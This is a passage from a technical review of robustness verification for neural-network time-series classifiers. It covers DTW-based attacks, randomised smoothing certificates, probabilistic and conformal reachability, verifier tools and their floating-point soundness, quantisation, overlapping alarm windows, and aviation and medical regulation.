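The distance is 0.1, which is just the change in height. A program finds it by filling in a table. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the smallest total difference over all ways of aligning the first $i$ readings of $x$ with the first $j$ readings of $z$. The program computes each entry by adding the difference between $x_i$ and $z_j$ to the smallest of the entries above, to the left, and diagonally above to the left. The last entry is the DTW distance. Many applications also set a window $w$ and match only readings at most $w$ steps apart.

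If the two pulses had the same height, the DTW distance between them would be 0, even though they are different recordings. A guarantee for any DTW radius, however small, must therefore cover every timing change the window allows.

### Timing errors as input sets

Simple delays need no new method. A delay by a whole number of samples produces one particular recording, and a verifier can put a noise box around it. Allowing up to five samples in either direction takes 11 such checks. If the software interpolates linearly between samples, a delay by a fraction of a sample gives

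$$x'_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,x_{t-1}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

which is a star set with one predicate variable, like the sets for offset and drift.

General warping is much harder to describe. The pulse at step 2 and the same pulse at step 3 have a DTW distance of 0, but the point halfway between them, $(0,1,1,0)$, has a distance of 2 from either. The set of all recordings within a small DTW distance is therefore not convex, and no single star set can represent it exactly. The permitted recordings form a star set for any one fixed alignment, but two recordings of four steps have 63 possible alignments, and two of 30 steps have about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$. Even if each reading can match only readings at most one step away, more than $10^{16}$ alignments remain for 30 steps.

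### Attacks that change timing

An attacker needs only one harmful recording from this set. In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) search for one by gradient descent. Recomputing the best alignment at every step would be slow, so they use one random alignment throughout. The sum of differences along any alignment is at least as large as the DTW distance, so if that sum is within the bound, the DTW distance is too. Different alignments lead to different attacks. They excluded alignments that match a few readings of one series with very many of the other, because the resulting recordings no longer resembled the originals.

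One attack targeted one-dimensional convolutional classifiers on data sets that include heart recordings and racket sports movements. With full knowledge of the network, it made the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong class for every recording. Like any attack, it cannot certify that a network is robust.

Belkhouja and colleagues also give a reason to distrust Euclidean distance. In one data set, some recordings from different classes are within a distance of 2 of each other, but standard attacks must change recordings by at least that distance to succeed on more than 70% of them. A ball of that radius around a recording can contain genuine recordings of another class, in which case no accurate classifier could be robust over the whole ball.

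Their DTW theorem is weaker support for their approach. For the same bound, the DTW set contains the Euclidean set, because matching every reading with its direct counterpart is one of the permitted alignments. The larger set gives an attacker more options, but it also includes every recording of the wrong class that is in the Euclidean set. DTW therefore describes harmless changes better only if a smaller bound is enough to include them.

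### Randomised smoothing

A verifier cannot check every alignment, so the certificates for timing changes rely on randomised smoothing, which modifies the classifier. The software makes many noisy copies of a recording, runs the network on each, and reports the most common class, or it can report the median for a numerical score. The noisy copies of two similar recordings overlap so much that the result cannot change abruptly between them.

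Suppose the software adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading, and a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$ score below some threshold. For any $x'$ within Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$, the share is then at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. For $r = \sigma$, a share of 84.1% at $x$ guarantees at least 50% at $x'$, so the median stays below the threshold.

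This argument does not depend on the network's structure, so it works equally well for LSTMs and transformers. The software adds the random noise, so the distribution of that noise is known. The sensor's own error can have any shape or cause, including an attack, as long as its Euclidean length is at most $r$. However, the guarantee does not apply to the original network, and the software can only estimate $p$ from samples, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

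### A certificate for the mean

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses random noise to certify robustness in terms of statistical features, such as the mean and standard deviation of each channel. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise centred on zero to some copies of a recording and the same noise plus a constant shift to others. If both groups produce the same winning class, the algorithm computes a limit $\delta$ on the shift from the vote shares, using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

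Belkhouja and Doppa's theorem compares two votes whose noise differs only by a constant shift, so it can cover a constant offset but not changes that leave the mean the same. It therefore does not support their conclusion that the class cannot change for any recording whose channel means are within $\delta$ of the original's. If the software subtracts the mean from every recording, for example, all recordings have a mean of 0, and their conclusion would require the classifier to put them all in the same class. CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of workshop slides, presents bounds for other statistical features as a consequence of the bound for the mean, so those bounds have the same problem.

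The printed formula also wrongly shrinks the permitted offset as noise increases, because it divides by the sum of the entries of the noise's covariance matrix. More noise should allow a larger offset, since it makes the two distributions overlap more. The divergence between two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance depends on the inverse of the covariance matrix. Using the inverse gives the same result as the printed formula only in special cases, such as independent noise with a variance of 1. The algorithm also treats the vote shares in its sample as exact.

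The smoothing argument gives a correct bound for an offset. An offset of $\delta$ in one feature over $T$ steps has a Euclidean length of $\delta\sqrt{T}$, so a smoothing radius $r$ covers offsets up to $r/\sqrt{T}$. With $r = 0.5$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 0.05.

### A DTW-certified anomaly detector

In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) derived the first certificate for DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detection, a two-class problem in which the detector scores each stretch of signal and labels it "anomalous" if the score is above a threshold and "normal" otherwise. They leave extending it to general classification for future work.

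The method first smooths the detector by taking the median score over noisy copies, which gives a Euclidean radius $r$. To convert this into a DTW radius, it draws an envelope around the recording whose edges at step $t$ are the lowest and highest readings within $w$ steps of $t$. A change in timing alone keeps every reading inside this envelope. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance from reading $x_t$ to the farther edge, and

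$$R = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \Delta_t^2}.$$

Changes in timing alone can then move the recording by at most $R$. A recording farther than $r$ from the original must extend outside the envelope by at least $r - R$, and its DTW distance is at least that amount. (Liu and colleagues take the square root of the summed squared differences, which makes DTW and Euclidean distances comparable.) Every recording with a DTW distance below $r - R$ therefore lies within the Euclidean radius $r$, where the smoothed detector's answer cannot change. If $r$ is no larger than $R$, there is no certificate.

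Liu and colleagues state a larger radius,

$$\sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M,$$

where $M$ is the largest $\Delta_t$. Their derivation assumes that a recording sticks out of the envelope least if it does so at a single step, but it can stick out less if the excess is spread over several steps. For two readings with $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = 1$ and $r = 2$, the published formula gives 0.73, while spreading the excess evenly gives 0.59. For a stretch of 50 steps, the published radius can be up to seven times as large as the argument supports. Both formulas require $r > R$, so the error does not affect which recordings receive a certificate.

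The conversion also adds no protection beyond the Euclidean certificate, since the DTW set lies inside the Euclidean ball. Consider a recording that is zero except for one spike of height $s$. With a window of four steps, the spike widens the envelope at nine steps, so $R = 3s$. The experiments used 1,000 noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.5$. Even if the classifier gives all 1,000 the same label, the certified radius is only 1.23 at the required 99.9% confidence. The recording therefore cannot be certified if the spike is higher than about 0.41. Slowly changing signals are much easier to certify, because a small change in timing barely alters their readings.

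The tests used three detectors, stretches of 50 steps, and eight data sets, including telemetry from a Mars rover and the workload of 28 servers. The table shows the results for one detector, COUTA. The best possible F1 score is 1.

| Data set | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Share certified | Mean published radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51% | 0.037 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.675 | 0.624 | 78% | 0.083 |
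| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.911 | 0.706 | 56% | 0.057 |
| SWAN | 0.780 | 0.738 | 15% | 0.022 |
| Credit card | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |
| Water | 0.515 | 0.598 | 95% | 0.070 |
| UCR-1 | 0.672 | 0.949 | 69% | 0.177 |
| UCR-2 | 0.886 | 0.842 | 39% | 0.022 |

Smoothing raised the F1 score in 13 of the 24 combinations of detector and data set and lowered it in 11. The detector with the highest certified share had become useless on the credit card data. Only 0.17% of the credit card test data are anomalous, so a detector that flags everything would have an F1 score of about 0.003, which is the value in the table. Such a detector is easy to certify because its output never changes.

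The paper also lists maximum radii above 2 for some detectors at the same noise level. These radii cannot come from 1,000 copies, which support a radius of at most 1.23. A radius of 2.3 would require millions of copies.

Longer recordings and wider windows make certification harder. On the server data, the certified share fell from 94% for 10 steps and a window of two to 33% for 200 steps and a window of ten. Adding more noise usually increases the certified share but can make detection much worse. Raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 on the same data increased the share from 83% to 95%, while the F1 score dropped from 0.673 to 0.315.

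Liu and colleagues also attacked the detectors with changes of up to 1.0 in DTW distance. On UCR-1, their detector kept an F1 score of 0.948, compared with 0.761 for a smoothed detector with a Euclidean certificate. The attack is far larger than the average certified radius, so the DTW certificate does not guarantee this result. The certificate also cannot explain the advantage, because the software computes the radius after the decision. The median or an additional denoising step is a more likely reason.

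The main drawback is that the detector has to run 1,000 times for each stretch of signal. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 stretches could produce about ten wrong certificates.

### How far random errors cancel

Smoothing still protects against the worst disturbance within a radius. It does not measure the probability that ordinary sensor noise causes a misclassification, which depends strongly on how errors at different times are related.

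Suppose a classifier averages 100 readings, each with an error spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$. If the errors are independent, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about $0.058\,e$, by the same calculation as for the sum of 30 readings earlier. The largest possible error in the average is $e$.

Suppose the class changes when the average is more than $e/4$ too high. The table shows how often this happens when the errors are related in different ways, with each reading's error still between $-e$ and $e$. In the second row, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation weakens steadily as errors get further apart in time.

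| Errors over time | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the class changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.058\,e$ | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbours | $0.24\,e$ | about 15% |
| Same error at every step | $0.58\,e$ | 37.5% |
| Chosen by an attacker | – | certain |

An engineer who checked only the size of individual errors could not tell these cases apart. A probability calculated by assuming independent noise would be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 if the sensor's errors were correlated as in the second row.

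### Probabilistic star sets

StarV, whose LSTM analysis was described earlier, can also compute such probabilities. A probabilistic star, or ProbStar, is a star set whose predicate variables follow a truncated Gaussian distribution. It passes through affine layers and ReLU splits like an ordinary star set. After the last layer, the verifier finds the part of each star that lies in the unsafe region and adds up the probability of the inputs that lead there.

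Because exact splitting can produce a huge number of stars, Tran and colleagues also offer a mode that drops stars whose probability is below a chosen limit. This mode returns lower and upper bounds on the probability instead of a single value.

The tests of both modes used the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, which do not process time series. For one network and property, the exact mode produced 376,352 output stars in 21 minutes and found a violation probability of about 9 in a million. Dropping unlikely stars cut the time to under four minutes but gave only a range for the probability, from 4 in a million to 5.4%.

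A control experiment in the same study contradicts the exact result. Tran and colleagues drew 10 million random inputs and estimated a violation probability of 0.4 in a million, which corresponds to four violations. If the true probability were 9 in a million, there should have been about 90. The exact mode added up the probabilities of 80,621 small regions, so tiny numerical errors in each may have accumulated. Tran and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

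The upper bound also depends on the input limits, which contained 98.66% of the Gaussian distribution in this test. Counting every input outside them as unsafe would raise the bound from 9 in a million to 1.34%. If a sensor's noise has no strict maximum, the inputs left out of the analysis can therefore account for most of the risk.

A ProbStar can represent noise that is correlated over time, because correlated Gaussian errors are an affine map of independent ones. The engineer has to supply the correlations, and the result is wrong if the correlations are. The method works only for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, which excludes LSTMs. Tran and colleagues list recurrent networks for time series as future work for their probabilistic checks of behaviour over time.

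*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) uses a simpler description of the noise. It starts from an ellipsoid that contains the random input with a chosen probability and derives a lower bound on the probability of a safe output. The covariance matrix determines the ellipsoid's shape, so the ellipsoid can account for correlation over time. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality still gives a valid ellipsoid, but a much larger one. For 510 readings and a probability of 95%, it is about 4.3 times as wide as the ellipsoid for Gaussian noise.

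### Conformal reachability in NNV3

Conformal inference replaces the analysis of the network with a statistical argument about samples. Its only assumption about the distribution is exchangeability, meaning that the samples' order does not affect their joint probability (Paul and Schaffer, 2024, *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*).

In NNV3, the engineer first chooses a distribution over the perturbation set. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* describes the remaining steps. The tool draws random inputs from the set and trains a small surrogate network to imitate the original one. It then runs both networks on fresh calibration samples and records how far their outputs differ. Finally, it enlarges the surrogate's reachable set by a box that accounts for these differences and uses the result as the reachable set of the original network.

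Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* why the method uses a surrogate. A box drawn directly around sampled outputs is valid but far too loose when a network has many outputs. The differences between the network's outputs and those of a similar surrogate are small, so a box around them is tighter. Training a surrogate becomes impractical when many input values are disturbed, so their newer version builds one from the convex hull of sampled outputs, without training.

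The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the probability that a new random input from the chosen distribution produces an output in the set. Confidence is the probability that the calibration samples yield a set with at least the promised coverage. Tumlin and colleagues required 0.999 for both and used 9,230 calibration samples.

This number follows from a short calculation if the box is just large enough for all the calibration differences except the largest. Suppose the set covered only 99.9% of the distribution. On average, about nine of the 9,230 samples would then fall outside, but at most one does. The probability of such a lucky sample is

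$$0.999^{9230} + 9230 \cdot 0.001 \cdot 0.999^{9229} \approx 0.0009994,$$

just below the permitted 0.001. With 9,229 samples it would be just above.

Tumlin and colleagues demonstrated the method on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, not on time series. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random and verified all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each. They point out that the resulting output set is not an over-approximation, so some perturbed inputs may have outputs outside it. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* likewise describes the method as verifying properties with high probability under a given distribution, not for all perturbations.

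With 99.9% coverage, a monitor that classifies a new sensor recording every second could have about 86 outputs outside the set each day, out of 86,400 classifications. Not all of these would be misclassified, but the guarantee does not rule out misclassification for any of them. The exceptions may also be concentrated in certain kinds of input. DEEL's *Theory overview* notes that conformal coverage is an average, which can be too low for some kinds and too high for others.

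The method remains valid when noise is correlated over time, because each sample is a whole disturbed recording, but the samples must contain the same correlation as the real noise. In the earlier example with 100 independent errors, 9,230 samples would probably include none with an average error above $e/4$. The conformal set could then miss the outputs that a constant offset produces, even though every recording with such an offset lies inside the perturbation set. An attacker can choose a recording from the uncovered 0.1%.

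### Assumptions compared

The table compares these guarantees with a worst-case proof. The offset row refers to the corrected bound, not to the claim about all recordings with a similar mean.

| Guarantee | What is random | What it assumes about the disturbance | Noise correlated over time | Disturbance chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | nothing | it stays in the perturbation set | covered | covered |
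| Smoothing with a DTW radius | noise added by the software | its DTW distance is within the radius | covered, apart from sampling error | covered, apart from sampling error |
| Smoothing with an offset bound | noise added by the software | it is a constant offset within the bound | covered only if the error is constant | covered only if the attack is an offset |
| Probabilistic star set | the sensor noise | it is Gaussian within fixed limits, with known mean and covariance | covered if the covariance is right | not covered |
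| Conformal reachable set | the sampled disturbances | it has the same distribution as the samples | covered on average if the samples have the same correlation | not covered |

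## Tool support, deployed software and certification

The guarantees described so far apply to a network as a mathematical function, with exact weights and one recording as input. A monitoring device runs a program that approximates this function. Other software filters the data first, and the device often combines many classifications into one alarm. Any of these steps can make the guarantee fail on the device.

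### Tools for recurrent and time-dependent networks

Tumlin and colleagues, who develop NNV3, compare it with 15 other verification tools. They report that three of the 16 accept recurrent networks and that only NNV3 accepts time-dependent networks, which read series of varying length. The second finding overstates the gap between NNV3 and the other tools, because a convolutional network that reads recordings of one fixed length needs no special support. Seven tools solved the whole Collins benchmark, which uses such networks.

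The count for recurrent networks is also too low for the field as a whole. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where each team describes its own tool, the teams behind two more tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, list recurrent networks and transformers as supported. α,β-CROWN won the contest using linear bounds and branch and bound, and PyRAT came third using zonotopes. PROVER and StarV, which both analysed LSTMs in the experiments described earlier, bring the total to at least five.

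These statements of support have had little independent testing. None of the benchmarks described in the competition report contains a recurrent network. Only the description of the Collins benchmark mentions time series, and its networks perform regression, not classification.

Independent tests matter because verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties and nnenum had 58. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and came second. But the contest can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. A manufacturer would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

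### Transformers

NNV3 does not support attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate time steps to each other, although its developers have begun work on it. This is a serious gap for time series because transformers were the largest group among the new classifiers of 2025.

Attention scores the similarity of every pair of time steps by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the recording. Softmax turns these scores into weights, which are used to average a third set of vectors. A verifier therefore has to bound products of disturbed quantities, as in an LSTM, as well as the exponentials and divisions in softmax. The number of pairs grows with the square of the recording's length, from 900 for 30 time steps to 90,000 for 300.

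The contest tested this on two small image-classification transformers with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases robust, PyRAT proved 70, and ACT reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. Nobody found a counterexample, so the contest counted all of ACT's proofs as correct, which they may well be, although it could not check them.

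The closest case for time series is probably *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a classifier that predicts whether a speaker has finished talking. It processes up to eight seconds of sound with the encoder of Whisper Tiny, a speech transformer, and about one second of video with a convolutional network. VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark with the same name but no description, which probably uses this classifier. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples for all 50 instances. If this is the same network, verifiers have refuted the robustness of a transformer that classifies time series, but the counterexamples don't show whether the verifiers' bounds are tight enough to prove robustness. Neither the contest report nor the NNV3 paper contains such a proof.

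### Why rounding can invalidate a proof

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In exact arithmetic,

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 1.$$

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{24}+1$ has no exact 32-bit representation and rounds to $2^{24}$. Subtracting first gives 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, both orders give 1.

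Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for the network's exact mathematical function and still be wrong about the deployed program. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds contain the exact output. The deployed program's output can differ from the exact one because the program may use a different precision or add numbers in a different order, and on parallel hardware that order can change from run to run. The paper proves that interval arithmetic carried out in one order can miss a result that another order produces, and that the same problem affects verifiers based on linear bounds or zonotopes.

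They also tested eight verifiers on networks built to behave differently under different arithmetic, and none was correct in every test. The eight included β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which belong to the family of methods behind α,β-CROWN. PyRAT was not tested. Its developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but a user should ask whether this claim applies to the exact network or to the deployed program.

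For an ordinary network, an engineer can often cover rounding with a safety margin. When a program adds $n$ numbers in any order, the error is at most about

$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i|,$$

where $u = 2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit numbers. The CERN classifier averages each output channel over 630 time steps. If the values lie between 0 and 1, rounding can shift such an average by at most about 0.00004. Later layers may amplify this error, but an engineer can bound it in the same way. If it changes each class score by at most $e$, a proof that the winning score leads by more than $2e$ also holds for the program.

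In a recurrent network, rounding adds a small error at every time step, just as sensor noise does. If old errors fade, the total error stays bounded, as in the earlier examples with a recurrent weight of 0.5. A network with extremely large weights may have a rounding bound so wide that no proof succeeds, which is the right outcome if the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

Szász and colleagues point out that deterministic deployment would help a great deal, although they do not propose a verifier that solves the problem. With deterministic deployment, a verifier's bounds hold for the program if both use exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. They suspect that finding the worst order of operations for an unknown environment is computationally intractable in general. Fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces numbers evenly, is another option because its rounding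 error has a fixed limit.

The contest organisers have a similar problem when they check counterexamples. In 2026 they evaluated every submitted input with one fixed version of the software. If an output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to overrule another tool's proof. They acknowledge that such borderline cases can depend on the implementation.

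### Verifying the program itself

General software verifiers analyse program code, including its floating-point operations, so they could avoid the gap between the network and the program. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 pieces of C code with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3% and none in 86%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

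One of the examples is the activation function

$$\mathrm{softsign}(x) = \frac{x}{1+|x|},$$

which never decreases in exact arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, $x = 15$ gives 0.9375, while a value about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994. After rounding, the denominator has grown by about 0.0000038 and the numerator by only 0.0000029, so the result falls slightly. A monotonicity proof for the exact function would therefore be false for the program, although only by a tiny amount. An engine monitor could reasonably allow such a dip, but the written requirement would have to include the tolerance.

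LSTMs depend heavily on tanh and the exponential function, which C programs usually take from a standard library. The C standard does not specify exactly how these functions round, so two devices can produce slightly different results from the same code. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for the library functions but saw no visible improvement.

### Rounded weights

Small devices often store a network's weights with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. With 8 bits, rounding can change a weight by about 0.2% of the range of weights in its layer, so a robustness proof for the original network does not cover the quantised one.

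NNV3 can represent these changes with ModelStar, a star set whose predicate variables describe errors in the weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$ with an unknown error $\beta$:

$$(w+\beta)\,x = wx + \beta x.$$

If $x$ is fixed, this is linear in $\beta$ and a star set represents it exactly. If $x$ also contains sensor noise $\alpha$, the product $\alpha\beta$ appears and the verifier needs an over-approximation.

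Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a network that classifies handwritten digits. ModelStar proved that 8-bit rounding errors in one layer would not change the predicted class for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. They changed only one layer at a time, whereas quantisation normally affects every layer. ModelStar supports fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers, and its developers expect to extend it to other linear layers. It does not yet model fixed-point calculations, so a proof covers rounded weights but not the rounding that the device performs while it runs the network.

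Recurrent networks reuse the same rounded weight at every time step, so small rounding errors can have a larger effect. A linear unit $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with a constant input of 1 settles at $1/(1-w)$. Rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 8 bits changes each one by up to about 0.004. For $w = 0.5$, the unit then settles between 1.98 and 2.02 instead of at 2. For $w = 0.99$, it settles between 71 and 167 instead of at 100. Quantisation therefore needs particular care in networks with a long memory.

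### Alarms that use overlapping windows

A monitor typically classifies overlapping windows of readings, such as 1 to 30, then 2 to 31, and raises an alarm based on several consecutive results. A proof for one window covers only that window. If every window is provably robust, the alarm is robust too, because it depends only on the windows' classes. If some windows are not, the alarm may still be robust, but proving this requires analysing all the windows together.

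Take windows of only two readings. A simple classifier reports "rising" if the second reading is higher than the first, and the alarm sounds if at least one of two consecutive windows is rising. The readings are 1, 1.5 and 2, each with an error $\alpha_t$ of up to 0.4. The scores of the two windows are

$$s_1 = 0.5 + \alpha_2 - \alpha_1, \qquad s_2 = 0.5 + \alpha_3 - \alpha_2.$$

Each score can fall to −0.3, so neither window is robust. If a verifier wrongly treats the noise in the two windows as independent, it allows both scores to be negative at once and cannot rule out a missed alarm. But the middle reading belongs to both windows. The same error $\alpha_2$ that lowers one score raises the other, and it cancels in their sum:

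$$s_1 + s_2 = 1 + \alpha_3 - \alpha_1 \ge 0.2.$$

At least one score is therefore always positive and the alarm always sounds.

Treating the windows as independent in a worst-case analysis can make a true property impossible to prove, but it cannot lead to a false proof, because it only adds combinations of windows that never occur. In a probability calculation, the same assumption can make a system look much safer than it is.

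Suppose a monitor averages 30 readings and sounds an alarm only when two consecutive averages exceed a threshold. The readings have independent Gaussian errors, which push any one average over the threshold 1% of the time. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 readings, so their averages have a correlation of 29/30, and both exceed the threshold in about 0.73% of cases. Requiring two results in a row therefore removes only about a quarter of the false alarms. Using windows with no shared readings would reduce the rate to 0.01%, removing 99% of the false alarms, but would delay the alarm by up to 30 steps.

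To analyse overlapping windows correctly, a verifier can use one copy of the network per window and give shared readings the same predicate variables. Until recently, the standard format for verification problems could not express properties that use one network several times. The competition report describes a new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, that removes this limitation, and PyRAT's developers say their tool can track relations between several inputs and networks. Ten windows still require ten copies of the network. The verifier can avoid some of this work if the network is convolutional, because the early layers compute the same values for the shared readings, except near the edges of the window.

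### Filters and normalisation before the network

If a proof starts from filtered data, its noise bounds may not match the sensor. Consider a common smoothing filter,

$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t.$$

If each raw reading $x_t$ can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, so can each smoothed value, but the difference between two neighbouring smoothed values can be wrong by at most $0.2\,\varepsilon$. A box of size $\varepsilon$ around the smoothed data allows an error of $2\varepsilon$ in that difference, ten times as much, so a proof may fail because of sudden jumps that the filter would have removed. Because the filter is linear, a star set that starts from the raw readings excludes these jumps.

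The filter's output in the window also depends on readings from before the window. After 30 steps, the old filter value still has a weight of about 4%. The perturbation set therefore has to cover errors in those earlier readings or bound the filter's starting value. PROVER's proofs already start from raw sound samples and include the audio preprocessing.

Rescaling each window by its own mean and standard deviation is harder to verify, because one faulty reading changes every rescaled value in the window. If each reading can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the standard deviation $s$ also changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so a verifier can bound the division. Suppose $s = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a reading lies 1 above the mean, so its rescaled value is 2. After the disturbance, the reading is between 0.8 and 1.2 above the new mean, and the standard deviation is between 0.4 and 0.6.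 Dividing these intervals gives a range from 1.33 to 3. This range is valid but too wide, because it ignores the fact that the numerator and denominator depend on the same readings.

If the window is almost flat and $s$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the lower bound on the standard deviation is zero and simple interval division gives no upper bound. The classifier may really be fragile in this case, since rescaling an almost flat signal magnifies its noise. Setting a minimum divisor in the device's software would limit this effect and make a proof easier.

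### Proofs under a time limit

A monitor that produces one window per second must verify each window within a second, unless it can process several at once. The star-set analysis of the engine network took far longer than a second when there was noise in one feature at every time step. NNV3 was fast enough on average for the Collins benchmark, but it ran on a 24-core workstation, which is more powerful than most monitoring devices.

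Contest results do not show how quickly a verifier would respond in live use either. Verifiers had an average of almost six minutes for each Collins instance, and the organisers adjusted the time limits for each tool's start-up time. Start-up took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, so a live monitor would have to keep the verifier running between windows. Complete verifiers also have very uneven run times, as the speaker-recognition experiments showed, so a low average does not guarantee that verification of the next window will finish in time.

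Engineers can instead do most of the verification before deployment. A device could then quickly check whether a new input lies inside a verified region, as in the satellite study, or use a precomputed Lipschitz constant. Both methods leave some inputs without a guarantee.

The device also needs a rule for inputs whose proofs do not finish in time. If it suppressed every alarm without a finished proof, a slow computation could cause it to miss a real fault. It would be safer to report the class immediately and mark it as unverified, or to switch to a simpler backup check.

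### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the steps that show that a trained model meets its requirements. In the joint project ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the aim as finding opportunities for formal methods in the design assurance of systems that use machine learning. The project's practical test used a regression network that estimates remaining useful life.

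According to Cofer's (2023) slides, the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key certification objectives. A means of compliance is an accepted way to meet an objective, and an applicant can normally propose another. A robustness proof could therefore be useful evidence, but the proposal does not make one compulsory.

The same slides describe robustness more broadly than most verification papers do, including the system's response to inputs near the boundary of its operational design domain (the range of conditions it is built for). They compare this with the abnormal inputs that DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, requires developers to test. Proofs for small disturbances around ordinary recordings do not cover such inputs. The "if-then" properties in the Collins benchmark come closer because they apply to whole ranges of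 sensor values.

EASA also used the first findings of a later research project, MLEAP, in the second issue of its concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning applications. According to EASA, the project investigated robustness, representative data and guarantees of generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. One of its test cases converted air traffic control speech to text, which again involves time series.

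EASA then published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

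The industry standard for certifying airborne systems with machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is also still in development, according to Kirov's 2026 conference talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. So for now, a manufacturer that wants to use a robustness proof has to agree with the regulator on what the proof should cover and how to check the tool that produced it.

### What medical-device regulators ask for

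The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also covers AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions errors, faults and inputs designed to mislead a model, but does not require formal verification.

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers validate performance on data that represent the intended patients and manage risks throughout the product's life, but it does not call for formal robustness proofs. The maker of a heart monitor could still submit a proof as additional evidence, but would have to show that the proof's perturbation set matches the noise and electrode faults that occur in patients.
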